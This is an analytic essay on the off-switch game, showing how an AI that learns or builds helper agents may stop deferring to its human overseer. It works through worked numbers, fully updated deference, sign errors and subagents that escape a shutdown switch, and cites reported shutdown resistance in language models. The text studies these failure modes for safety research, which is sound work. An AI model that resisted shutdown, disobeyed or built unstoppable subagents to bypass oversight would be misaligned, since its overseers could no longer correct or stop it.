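In a longer paper later in 2025, Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for communication that grows with message length, plus one extra unit if the robot defers, since the human then has to reply. The robot receives the comparisons before it chooses, so the penalty for them is the same for all three moves and only the extra unit affects the decision. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even if the human is rational. An uncertain robot with a rational human defers only if the expected gain offsets the extra unit. The hotel helper makes the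 same comparison of Δ with c.

The experimenters also simulated the game 1,000 times, each time giving robots thirty noisy comparisons from a randomly generated human. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences, as a fixed-estimate helper does, never deferred. They tried three ways of tracking the remaining uncertainty, some cruder than others, and all three led to similar decisions.

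They advise a human who wants to keep her supervisory role not to penalise messages to the robot. This would remove c from the helper's calculation, but it would not restore the Δ that the helper lost by learning. After good news, the hotel helper would still gain nothing by asking. Removing the penalty may even weaken deference, because Alice could then send more comparisons in advance, which would leave the robot less to learn from her final decision.

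### When Alice makes mistakes

If Alice is rational and asking is free, evidence can at most make the helper indifferent about asking. If she makes mistakes, evidence can push its average Δ below zero. In the hotel example with β = 10, waiting for her is worth about 16.5 to the builder, so the builder's Δ is about 6.5 and it asks. Reading the receipts and never asking is still worth 17.5, so the helper's average Δ is about −1.

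This helper doesn't ask Alice after either good or bad news. After good news, Δ is about −1.3, because Alice could change the outcome only by refusing a booking she would have liked. After bad news, it is about −0.8, because the bad bookings she would approve outweigh the few good ones. The builder would have asked her, but it is better off with a helper that never does, even if there is no penalty for asking.

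The receipts were unusually clear evidence because they always showed correctly whether U was above or below 10. Noisy evidence is easier to work with when beliefs follow a bell curve. Suppose β is 1 and the builder's beliefs about some other action have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. Agrawal and colleagues proved that an agent with such beliefs waits only if the mean is within σ²/(2β) of zero. Here the limit is 2, so the builder waits. Waiting is worth about 1.21, compared with 1 for acting at once.

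Suppose the helper now gets a noisy measurement of U that reduces its variance from 4 to 1. The limit falls to 0.5. The builder can't predict the helper's new mean exactly, but it knows that the possible values follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a variance of 3, the amount the measurement removes. In about 61% of cases the helper's mean will be above 0.5, and it will act at once. In about 19% the mean will be below −0.5, and the helper will switch itself off. In the remaining 19%, after rounding, it will wait.

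The builder would also choose this helper, because one that takes the measurement and picks the best of its three moves is worth about 1.32 to the builder, compared with 1.21 for one that always waits. A helper that takes the measurement but never waits would still be worth about 1.30. The measurement is worth 0.30 to an agent with nobody to ask, and it lowers the average Δ by the same amount, from 0.21 to −0.09.

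*Should Robots be Obedient?* reaches a similar conclusion about a robot that takes orders from a human. If the human isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and acts on its estimate can always do better than one that obeys blindly. A robot that has learned enough from earlier orders may therefore have reason to disobey a later one.

### News that gives a helper more reason to ask

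The identity concerns an average, so a particular piece of news can still raise Δ. The confident builder whose range ran from −10 to 90 has a Δ of 0.5, so if asking costs 1, it books without asking. Suppose it creates a helper that can learn from the receipts whether the hotel is worth less than 20 to a rational Alice. There is a 30% chance that the helper learns it is, in which case its range narrows to −10 to 20. Booking is then worth 5 and asking is worth about 6.7 before the cost, so the helper's Δ is about 1.7 and it asks.

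This helper knows more than the builder, but it asks Alice in 30% of cases and the builder never would. Δ is 0 whenever the hotel is worth more than 20, but its average is still 0.5 because an agent with nobody to ask would book after either kind of news, which makes V(S) zero. The receipts are useful only for deciding when to consult Alice, and they raise the helper's value from 40 to about 40.2.

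Learning about Alice's judgement can have a similar effect. Suppose the original builder, with its range of −40 to 60, thinks she is equally likely to be alert and rational or to be half asleep and answering at random. Waiting is worth 18 if she is alert and 5 if she is half asleep, for an average of 11.5, so the builder's Δ is 1.5. A helper that finds out she is alert has a Δ of 8. If it finds out she is half asleep, its Δ is −5 and it books without asking. The average Δ is still 1.5, because the helper learns nothing about the hotel from her alertness, but it asks only half the time.

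So far Alice has known everything relevant about the booking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. It assumes that the human is rational and that asking itself has no downside. Under these assumptions, it proves that if one of the two knows everything relevant that the other knows, that one can decide alone without any loss. Alice already knows what the hotel is worth to her, so the receipts contain nothing she needs. Under the same assumptions, then, no helper can do better than one that always asks her.

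In one of their examples, an assistant has to delete some files using code that another agent has written. The human knows only whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows only which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each case, where not running it has a value of 0.

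| Human's computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant couldn't tell which code it had, it would do best to wait for the human every time. She would approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. An assistant that can tell does best to run the old code without asking and wait only when it has the new code, which raises the average to 1.75. Waiting with the old code would be worse than doing nothing, because the human can't see which code it is and would approve it on the new system, where it fails, and refuse it on the old one, where it works.

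In this example, the identity implies that the assistant's knowledge of the code leaves the average Δ at 0.5. But this is now the average of −1.5 with the old code and 2.5 with the new code, so the assistant stops asking half the time. Garber and colleagues prove that the effect can also run the other way. In some games of this kind, an assistant with strictly less information waits less often, even if the human infers nothing from being asked. So the identity determines how evidence changes the average incentive to defer for a given human policy, but not how often the helper will wait.

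### Chains of helpers

A helper can also build a helper of its own. If each helper in the chain learns more about the same action, the identity applies at every step, with each helper's posterior serving as the next one's prior. The average Δ can therefore only stay level or fall, however long the chain.

In the hotel example, suppose the first helper learns which half of the builder's range contains the value, and each later helper learns which half of the remaining range contains it. Suppose also that Alice is rational and that asking her lowers the payoff by 1.5.

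| Agent handling the booking | Average Δ | How often it asks | Value to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 8 | always | 16.5 |
| First helper | 0.5 | never | 17.5 |
| Second helper | 0.5 | 25% of the time | 17.63 |
| Third helper | 0.03 | never | 17.97 |

The second helper asks when it learns that the value lies between −15 and 10, because its Δ is 2, which is more than it loses by asking. The first helper knows only that the value lies between −40 and 10, so it thinks a good booking is less likely and doesn't ask. The third helper narrows the range again, and its Δ is never more than 0.25. Each helper is worth more to the builder than the one before, so the builder has no reason to object to any step.

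If the helpers kept learning until they knew U exactly, the average Δ would reach zero with a rational Alice and fall below zero with a noisy one. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent in this position, which treats its objective as settled and expects to gain nothing from being corrected. Human oversight can only hinder such an agent, because someone might stop it before it achieves its goal. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain of its objective will prefer to defer under the conditions of the off-switch game.

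For Clark, "settled" covers the agent's competence as well as its goal. A helper could know Alice's taste in hotels perfectly and still be unsure whether it had the right dates. U is the value of the actual booking, so doubts about the dates count towards Δ just as doubts about her taste do. If a chain of helpers learned only about her taste, this part of Δ would remain, as long as Alice could spot a wrong date.

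The result for chains assumes that each helper starts from its predecessor's beliefs and updates them correctly. It also covers only one action at a time. If the third helper came across another hotel and knew no more about it than the builder had known about the first, its Δ for that hotel would be 8 again.

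## Is a less deferential helper a fault or simply better informed?

The last helper in a long chain has almost no reason to ask Alice about the hotel. This suits her if its beliefs are right, because it books what she would have approved without bothering her. But if its beliefs are wrong, it may book a hotel she will hate without checking first. AI safety researchers have debated the same two possibilities for a single robot since around 2017, calling the problem "fully updated deference".

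### Deference after learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the problem in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital. He criticises a scheme in which people know an AI's goal better than the AI does, so they could ask it to shut down on the grounds that they will serve its goal better without it. Yudkowsky objects that the AI usually has a better option, which is to learn the goal by watching people and then pursue it directly. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now, because shutdown would prevent the learning.

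In his worked example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions (rules that score outcomes), U₁, U₂ and U₃, is the true one, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome scores well on all three. The AI believes that people know which function is right and would score fairly well on it if left to themselves. It starts to act on U₁, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of one half each.

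The AI could carry on with U₁, switch to U₂ or U₃, aim for the best compromise between those two, or shut down and leave matters to people. Shutting down beats the compromise when

0.5 · U₂(compromise) + 0.5 · U₃(compromise) < 0.5 · U₂(v₂) + 0.5 · U₃(v₃)

where v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were true. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI could score 100 if it knew the right function, that guessing wrong scores 0, and that the best compromise scores 50 either way. If people would score 70, the AI prefers to shut down. They needn't be as capable as the AI, or want exactly what its goal requires, so long as they can beat 50. The argument for deferring fails when a compromise is good enough. If the only remaining candidates are paperclips and staples, filling the universe half with each will probably score better than anything people would do.

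Yudkowsky then gives the AI one more option: avoid shutdown, gather evidence until there is little left to learn, and act on the result. If this option scores 95 in the illustration, it beats shutting down, which scores 70. The original off-switch game ends after one decision, so it leaves this option out.

A designer might try to close off this option by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people. But the AI had a reason to defer only because it believed that people's choices depend on the right function, and if they do, watching them is informative. If no observation could show which function is right, the AI will act on the average of the possibilities, as a fixed-estimate helper does, so it has no reason to defer either.

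A helper that starts with its builder's finished beliefs starts where Yudkowsky's extra option ends. At least for a time, Alice knows more than the original robot, and it seeks her verdict. She may never have such a period with the helper, even if no machine has ever resisted her, since the builder could have asked for her approval at every step and then passed on everything it learned.

### When the helper has learned correctly

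Whether a less deferential AI is at fault depends on whether it is right that shutting it down would be bad for people. Suppose its starting beliefs gave some probability to what people really want, and it has updated them properly. If it then expects shutdown to make people worse off, it will usually be right, and people lose little by failing to stop it. A more capable AI should be wrong less often. On this view, the problem in Yudkowsky's example comes from starting beliefs that give no probability to what people really want, and perhaps from commercial pressure to build AI that is powerful before it is accurate, rather than from reward uncertainty itself.

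This defence holds for the hotel helper if and only if its posterior is correct. The helper skips asking only when Δ is less than the asking cost, so Alice gains on average when it doesn't ask.

But many researchers hoped that uncertainty would spare them from having to get the goal right. If an AI will always accept correction, its designers can start with a poor account of what people want and fix it later. If the AI defers only while it is still learning, they need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. This is difficult because people don't reliably act on what they want. The procedure has to separate their preferences from their mistakes, and more data about their behavior isn't enough by itself to do that.

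Yudkowsky uses T for the goal an AI would settle on after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. He argues that if T is far from what people want, a sufficiently advanced AI will behave much as if its designers had programmed T into it from the start. It will also resist changes to its learning procedure, since a different procedure would lead it away from T. A helper that inherits the builder's beliefs and way of updating them will converge on the same T.

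Uncertainty could still be useful if the limit is far off, because people would have time to improve the procedure while the AI was still deferring. Delegation can use up some of this time. If the builder spends a year learning from Alice and then creates ten helpers with its finished beliefs, none of them gives her another year to notice what the builder got wrong.

### A doubt about the wrong thing

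Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky answered each other in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). To illustrate the problem, the post uses the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. People try to shut it down, pointing out that they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks them, they tell it red, and it makes red paperclips instead of shutting down.

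Russell replied that an AI could be this sure of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. In his proposal, the AI starts with weak beliefs and gradually converges, taking cautious actions and asking permission along the way. He also applied the off-switch game to Yudkowsky's extra option, "do nothing and keep observing." He argued that this is itself an action, and that people may have reason to object to it, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line. Unless the robot is certain what they will decide, it should propose this action too and let them refuse.

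Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He thinks that under any learning rule anyone can currently state, the AI's average goal would by then be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. Russell considered a much smaller error in the AI's goal, one that would still give people 99.9% of the value they could have had. They would probably still do far better than without help.

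Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much it helps to have the AI learn the goal. Russell considered it real progress, like writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences must be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that people would need to stop the AI only if the rule was flawed, and that an AI whose rule was missing one line wouldn't let anyone add it.

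According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct. A hotel helper could be in the same position as the paperclip AI if it was certain that Alice wanted a hotel and unsure only which floor she preferred. It would ask her about the floor, but her answer wouldn't correct its mistake if she had planned to stay with her sister.

Russell's condition, that the AI shouldn't rule out the truth, isn't always enough to let someone correct it in time. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the person wants. At one point, the right shape needs a block at the side next, while the wrong shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block at the side. The robot expects someone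 building the right shape to do this every time and someone building the wrong shape to do it half the time, so it doubles the odds on the right shape.

If the robot began with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, doubling the odds of the right one isn't enough, and the robot puts the last block on top. The person would have done no better by placing a block on top, because only the wrong shape calls for one there. So nothing the person does in that turn can stop the robot from building the wrong shape, even though it considered the right one possible throughout.

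The robot makes this mistake because it interprets each move as if the person were building alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also describe a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it. They prove that one move is then enough to reveal the goal in a certain class of tasks, whatever the robot believed beforehand. So a builder could make a helper easier to correct by changing how it interprets Alice, without making it less confident.

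### A sharper helper that is wrong

The normal-distribution version of the off-switch game shows how large the loss can be when the builder's model is wrong. Suppose an action is actually worth −5 to Alice and β is 1. The builder's beliefs have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, as in the earlier measurement example. Because the mean is within the limit of 2, the builder waits for Alice's decision. She lets an action this bad go ahead only 0.7% of the time, so the average loss is about 0.03.

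Suppose the builder creates a helper that wrongly narrows these beliefs to a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The limit falls to 0.5, so the helper acts at once and Alice loses 5, about 150 times as much. The helper has no sign of the error. It estimates that asking would have lost about 0.15, because Alice might have refused a good action by mistake. The figures in the table come from applying the published equations to this case.

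| | Builder | Wrongly sharpened helper |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of its beliefs | 1 and 4 | 3 and 1 |
| Probability it gives to the action being bad | 31% | 0.13% |
| Its move | waits | acts at once |
| Average result when the true value is −5 | −0.03 | −5 |
| Refusals needed to change its mind | 1 | 7 |

For the last row, suppose each agent can hear Alice's answer and still decide for itself. One refusal lowers the builder's average from 1 to about −0.6, so it drops the plan. The helper's average falls only from 3 to about 2.1, because the helper thinks Alice has probably made a mistake. If her mistakes are independent, an agent's average reaches zero after 2βμ/σ² refusals, which is half a refusal for the builder and six for the helper. The helper would therefore stop only after a seventh refusal.

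An agent with normally distributed beliefs and a positive mean prefers to wait exactly when a single refusal would change its mind. If one refusal wouldn't, the agent regards Alice's power to stop it as more likely to do harm than good.

The helper is still uncertain and hasn't ruled out −5. Enough refusals would lead it to the right answer, as Russell expects of an agent with reasonable starting beliefs, but it acts before it hears any. Bad luck is very unlikely to explain its error. A helper that correctly reduced its variance from 4 to 1 could reach a mean of 3 only after a measurement of about 3.7, seven and a half standard deviations from −5. More probably, it has misunderstood its evidence, perhaps by mistaking a colleague's receipts for Alice's.

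Even rare errors of this kind can outweigh the benefits of learning. When the evidence was sound, the same reduction in variance made the helper worth about 0.11 more than one that always waited. An error that turns a loss of 0.03 into a loss of 5 cancels this gain if it happens about 2% of the time.

### A sign error

A programming mistake can also give a robot the wrong model. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do. In 90% of cases, the robot has the correct reward function and follows her advice. In the other 10%, a programmer made a sign error, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Since both are more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever she says.

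The sign error and the bad version of the risky action occur together 5% of the time. A loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the average by 2.5, and no case gives a gain of more than 2, so the average result is negative however well the human plays. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown instruction. The human can now tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it starts the risky one. This arrangement is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

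The faulty robot is uncertain about the reward, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. But it considers only two values possible for the disastrous action, and both are wrong, so it can't reach the true value by learning more. The theorem that waiting is never the worse choice doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot's posterior is correct. Carey expects similar failures from wrong starting beliefs or a badly chosen discount rate, which sets how much weight the robot gives later rewards.

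A builder with this fault would choose a helper that shared it. If the builder tested a correctly programmed helper against its own reward function, it would calculate that the helper lost up to 53 in reward by choosing the safe action, but it would approve a copy of itself that ignored the human.

Hard-coding has a weakness too, because a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey tries to remove the motive by giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch leaves it even slightly worse off, but avoids the switch if there is a slight benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts. Carey concludes that this scheme also fails to make an agent preserve the shutdown property in its subagents. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify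 separately and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

### Missing and extra features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* examines how obedience changes as a robot learns from a series of orders. The robot scores actions by their features and uses the human's orders to estimate how much she cares about each feature. In the simulations, she chooses among ten actions with ten features and sometimes makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only her best orders. When the robot's model is correct, this decline in obedience improves the results.

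The decline in obedience is harmful if the robot's model leaves out features that the person cares about, because the robot then obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that follows every order. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it would with the correct model, and still does better than one that follows every order. Smitha Milli and her co-authors therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

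The same problem could arise with hotels. If Alice keeps refusing smoky rooms and the helper's model has no feature for smoke, the helper can explain her refusals only as mistakes or as dislike of something else about those rooms. If a builder makes the helper cheaper to run by keeping only the features that mattered in past bookings, it might remove the one that would explain her next refusal.

How a robot estimates a person's preferences also affects how obedient it is. Milli and her co-authors compared a robot that averages over its beliefs with one that ignores its starting beliefs and uses only the preferences that best fit the orders so far. The best-fit robot obeys the first order it hears as long as some set of preferences could justify it, and no other robot that acts on an estimate of the person's preferences is more obedient to that first order. Its behaviour also doesn't depend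 on having the right value for how often the person makes mistakes. But a helper that inherits the builder's record of past orders already has an estimate when it meets the person, so the result about first orders doesn't apply to it.

A robot using the best-fit method can check for missing features. It obeys for a trial period, which was ten orders in the simulations, and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to obey that order. If those estimates would often have led it to disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. A builder could give each new helper a similar trial period, though the helper would then obey some orders unnecessarily.

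Carey points out that such a check can fail when the robot's view of the world is wrong. Suppose a robot mistakes two different actions, one good and one bad, for the same action. It watches the human choose the good one every time and believes that it has predicted her perfectly. When the check ends, it carries out the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would pass the check and then ignore her instructions to stop.

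### What could the builder guarantee?

Neth argues that even the original robot isn't guaranteed to defer. Deference is guaranteed only if the robot maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and learns Alice's preferences perfectly from her answer. A builder that designs its own helper may be able to ensure that the helper meets some of these conditions.

Expected-utility maximisation is the easiest to secure, since a builder with full control over the helper's design could choose its decision rule. But the builder might not want a helper that maximises expected utility. Neth notes that many people give extra weight to the worst outcomes or dislike acting on unknown probabilities, and they may want machines that share these attitudes.

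Certainty that the helper will update correctly is harder to justify, because exact updating is intractable and the helper is a physical system that can malfunction. The builder could install that certainty anyway, but this would give the helper a false belief about itself. The builder could also improve the helper's updating and test it on simple problems, but Neth argues that any remaining doubt would make some free information worth refusing.

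The builder can't guarantee perfect access to Alice's preferences by design, because that access depends on her too. A better microphone wouldn't make her answers candid. The assumption of perfect access also matters more for a well-informed helper. The builder, with a range of −40 to 60, asks as long as the chance of a misleading answer is below nearly 31%. For the helper, bad news from the receipts narrows the range to −40 to 10, and the limit falls to about 6%. After good news, any chance of a misleading answer stops it from asking.

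Neth sees a dilemma in trying to prove that an AI will defer. Theorems with strong assumptions are interesting but may not apply to real machines, while those with weak assumptions apply more widely but show little. He thinks deferring in almost all cases isn't good enough, because a single failure could be irreversible. He uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident enough in the plan, and slightly doubtful that people's answers would reflect what they really wanted, would go ahead without asking.

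### When does shutdown matter?

Nearly everyone would want the robot to ask in the orange sky case, but most bookings aren't like that. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the behaviour people should want from an agent depends on the circumstances. He asks for an agent that, in specified circumstances, shuts down on request and doesn't try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursues its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, the circumstances that matter are those where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A helper that books an ordinary hotel without asking could meet this standard, even if it defers much less than its builder did.

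Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request changes what an agent believes. His dog would rather eat something revolting it has found on a walk, but prefers to drop it once he asks. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop when told to, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. If the agent cares about human preferences, disobeying also becomes worse in itself. He thinks anyone who expects agents to resist even urgent, well-explained requests must also defend the assumption that those agents will be badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them.

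He finds the experimental evidence too weak to establish this. In the largest study he reviews, Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen language models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models resisted it 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. None of Schlatter and colleagues' tests involved serious harm, so they don't show how the models would behave when the stakes are high.

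Thorstad's other concern is the "safety tax", the performance lost by making an agent safer. One example is an agent trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that it has no reason to resist shutdown. In a simple game, pressing a button gives the agent enough time to collect both coins instead of one, but the agent randomises between pressing it and not pressing it. It would do so even if a longer run offered far more coins. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters.

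A small change to the hotel example supports his point about requests, but only if the helper hasn't ruled out a disaster. Suppose the receipts have told the helper that the hotel is worth between 10 and 60, except for a 1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000 that Alice would recognise. With a rational Alice, Δ rises from 0 to 10, so even a well-informed helper asks unless asking loses more than 10. If Alice is noisy with β = 10 and tries to stop the booking, the probability of disaster rises from 1% to about 14%, more than enough for the helper to want to stop. A helper that had ruled out the disaster would treat the same attempt to stop it as a mistake and would still want to book.

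## Does acting through a helper escape the deference result?

Acting through a helper does not escape the deference result in the original game. If the robot builds a helper that books the hotel whatever Alice says, the result for her is the same as if the robot had booked it without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define acting at once as any move that "simply bypasses human oversight", such as disabling the off switch. Building a helper that nobody can stop also fits this definition, so Theorem 1 applies. If Alice is rational, a robot that thinks the booking could be good or bad for her does better by waiting. In the hotel example, the unstoppable helper is worth 10 to the robot and waiting is worth 18.

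A helper of any other design could at best make every good booking and no bad ones, which already happens when the robot waits for a rational Alice. So if asking her doesn't reduce the payoff, no helper can be worth more than 18. This bound and the hotel figures below are again extensions of the published equations.

Having a helper doesn't make a robot any more willing to wait, either. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, the confident robot valued asking Alice at about 39.7 and booking at 40, so it would book without asking her, whether directly or through a helper. Neth's doubts about the theorem apply in the same way to a robot that acts through a helper.

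A helper can change the decision if it is an easier way to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their model with a penalty for disabling the switch. Suppose disabling it lowers the confident robot's payoff by 1, while building an unstoppable helper lowers it by only 0.1. Disabling the switch is then worth 39, less than asking, but the helper is worth 39.9, so the robot builds it. Making the switch hard to disable protects Alice from this robot only if every other way of acting without her is also hard. The original hotel robot, with a Δ of 8, wouldn't build the unstoppable helper even if there were no penalty for doing so.

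### Choosing a helper is choosing an action

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong argued that a choice among subagents is usually interchangeable with a choice among ordinary actions. In his example, an AI is trying to maximise the number of paperclips, but its operators may later change its goal to staples. It has money to invest, and the best way to promote either product is to take over the company that makes it, General Paperclips or Staples United.

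Suppose an AI does its own trading. It can buy shares in General Paperclips and give up the right to trade again, or it can keep the right to sell them later and buy Staples United. If it hands its investments to a subagent instead, it can choose one that will only ever pursue paperclips or one that the operators can redirect to staples. Choosing the paperclip subagent has the same consequences as the permanent purchase, and choosing the redirectable subagent has the same consequences as keeping the right to trade. Armstrong thought that one could swap direct action and subagents in this way in most simple models.

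A rule about subagents alone would therefore miss what matters, which is whether the AI keeps its later decisions open. The AI could commit itself to paperclips without creating anything. Armstrong also doubted that anyone could write such a rule, because subagents are so hard to define. *The subagent problem is really hard* lists awkward cases, including a corporation, an employee, and a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. It also notes that a limit on an AI's computing time may do nothing to limit a subagent.

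The off-switch robot waits because it wants to avoid bad bookings, not because it follows a rule about its own conduct. A bad booking does Alice the same harm whoever makes it, so the robot doesn't need a definition of a subagent. Alex Mennen made a similar point in a comment on Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016). He suspected that stopping a superintelligent AI from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls it had no incentive to subvert by creating them, and Armstrong agreed.

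It isn't enough for an AI to like keeping its options open. Armstrong showed this by adding two options that would gain slightly more paperclip shares but destroy Staples United and most of the rest of the world. In the table, "or" marks a choice the AI can still make later.

| Option | Paperclip score | Staple score |
|---|---|---|
| Buy paperclip shares for good | 100 | 0 |
| Keep the right to trade | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
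| Destructive option, no later choice | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| Destructive option, with a later choice | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

The last option leaves the widest range of scores open, so an AI that valued flexibility for its own sake might choose it, even if its operators were almost certain to switch it to staples. Armstrong concluded that the AI has to value staples at least a little from the start.

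A robot that is uncertain about its goal already does this, because it weighs each possible goal by its probability of being right. Let p be the probability it assigns to staples. Keeping the right to trade is worth 100 whichever goal is right, while the destructive option, which leaves no later choice, has an expected value of 101(1 − p) − 1,000,000p. The robot therefore prefers to keep the right to trade when p is above about one in a million. If it were certain that the goal was paperclips, it would choose the destructive option to gain one point.

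### When the switch stops only the builder

*The subagent problem is really hard* also raises a more practical difficulty. Once an AI has created subagents for its task, "turning off the original AI is of little value", because people must also control or stop the subagents. In the hotel example, suppose the builder has handed the booking to a helper, and Alice has a switch that works only on the builder. The builder can leave the helper independent or link it to the switch so that it stops when the builder does.

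| Helper | Alice uses the switch | Alice leaves it alone | Value to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on regardless | U | U | 10 |
| Stops with its builder | 0 | U | 18 |

An independent helper has the same payoffs as acting at once, because Alice can still switch off the builder but this has no effect on the booking. The builder therefore prefers the linked helper by 8, its own Δ.

Armstrong warns that even an AI motivated to shut itself down has no reason to make its subagents shut down too. That is true of an AI that cares only about whether it is itself running. The hotel robot instead accepts shutdown because shutdown prevents bad bookings. If its helper made the booking anyway, the robot would see no point in being shut down.

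But the builder has no stronger reason to make the link than it would have had to wait. It would leave the link out if the link slowed the helper enough to lose more than 8 units, and the confident builder would leave it out if the loss were more than half a unit.

A link may also fail. If it works with probability r, the helper is worth 10 + 8r, or 17.6 when r is 95%. The loss grows if several helpers could each complete the booking. If there are ten and their links fail independently, there is about a 60% chance that all ten stop, and the arrangement is worth about 14.8. The builder can avoid this loss by asking Alice before it creates any helpers.

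Sometimes Alice will switch off the builder for a reason that has nothing to do with the hotel, such as installing an update. A linked helper would then abandon a booking worth 10 on average. If this happens with probability s, and otherwise she uses the switch exactly when the booking is bad, the linked helper is worth 18(1 − s). The builder would choose the link only if s is below about 44%, and the confident builder only if s is below about 1.2%. Both would do better with a link that stopped the helper only when Alice objected to the booking.

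Armstrong considered a more general link. If every subagent shared the original agent's values, and the agent had a well-defined goal to "die", that goal might cause all the subagents to die too. Such a goal is much harder to define than stopping a single booking, and Armstrong noted that nobody had a good definition. A poor one could even give an AI new reasons to create subagents. For example, an AI that counted any influence after its death as a failure would have a reason to create powerful subagents to undo that influence.

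### When Alice approves only once

If the builder asks Alice before it creates the helper, her approval may be out of date by the time the helper acts. Suppose a rational Alice has approved the hotel, so its value to her is between 0 and 60. Before the helper pays, there is a 50% chance that the value drops by 40, perhaps because her meeting moves to another part of town. Alice knows whether this has happened, but the helper doesn't. She may have no further say, or she may have a standing switch, which works until the helper pays.

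| Arrangement | If nothing changes | If the value drops by 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper carries on after one approval | 30 | −10 | 10 |
| Alice has a standing switch | 30 | 3.3 | 16.7 |

After the drop, the value lies between −40 and 20. Alice stops two thirds of these bookings and lets through the rest, which are worth 10 on average. The standing switch therefore turns an average loss of 10 into an average gain of about 3.3. Allowing for the 50% chance that nothing changes, the builder gains about 6.7 on average by giving her the switch.

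Alice's first approval settled whether the hotel was good for her at the time, but not whether it would still be good later. A helper that nobody can stop after the first approval is like the AI that buys paperclip shares and gives up the right to trade. Its builder has made all the later decisions at once, before Alice has the information needed to make them well.

The helper could get the same benefit by asking her again just before it pays, which would be worth 16.7 − c. With a standing switch, it doesn't have to interrupt her, but she has to be paying attention. If she notices a change and remembers to act on it with probability m, the switch is worth 10 + 6.7m. At m = 0.7, that is about 14.7, so asking again would be better if c is less than 2.

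A standing switch also lets Alice make mistakes. If she is rational, the switch is worth having however small the chance of a change. But suppose her first approval was reliable and her later decisions are noisy, with β = 10. With a 50% chance of a drop, the switch is still worth about 15, compared with 10 for carrying on. If nothing can change, it loses about 1.3, because she will sometimes stop a good booking. The builder gains by giving her the switch only if the chance of a drop is above about 10.5%.

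The helper also has to know that things may change. If the builder gives it a range of 0 to 60 and no reason to expect a drop, it will be certain that the booking is good, and it will conclude that Alice has made a mistake when she tries to stop it. A careful builder would therefore copy its doubts about the future into the helper along with its beliefs about the hotel.

### When the helper knows something Alice doesn't

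Armstrong gives an example of how much a helper can learn after its builder has stopped. An AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the others for good. The AI will fall asleep a few seconds before the right door is announced, but it can program a simple robot to act while it sleeps. A robot that picks a door at random has a 1% chance of success, while one that listens to the announcement is certain to succeed. The builder therefore has good reason to build the robot that listens, but that robot will then know something that its builder never knew and that the human in charge may not know either.

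In the original off-switch game, the human knows the true value of the action when she decides, so the game doesn't cover this case. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in their partially observable off-switch game. The moves are the same, but the human and the assistant each observe only part of the situation that determines their shared payoff. Both know the rules, and the researchers look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest average payoff.

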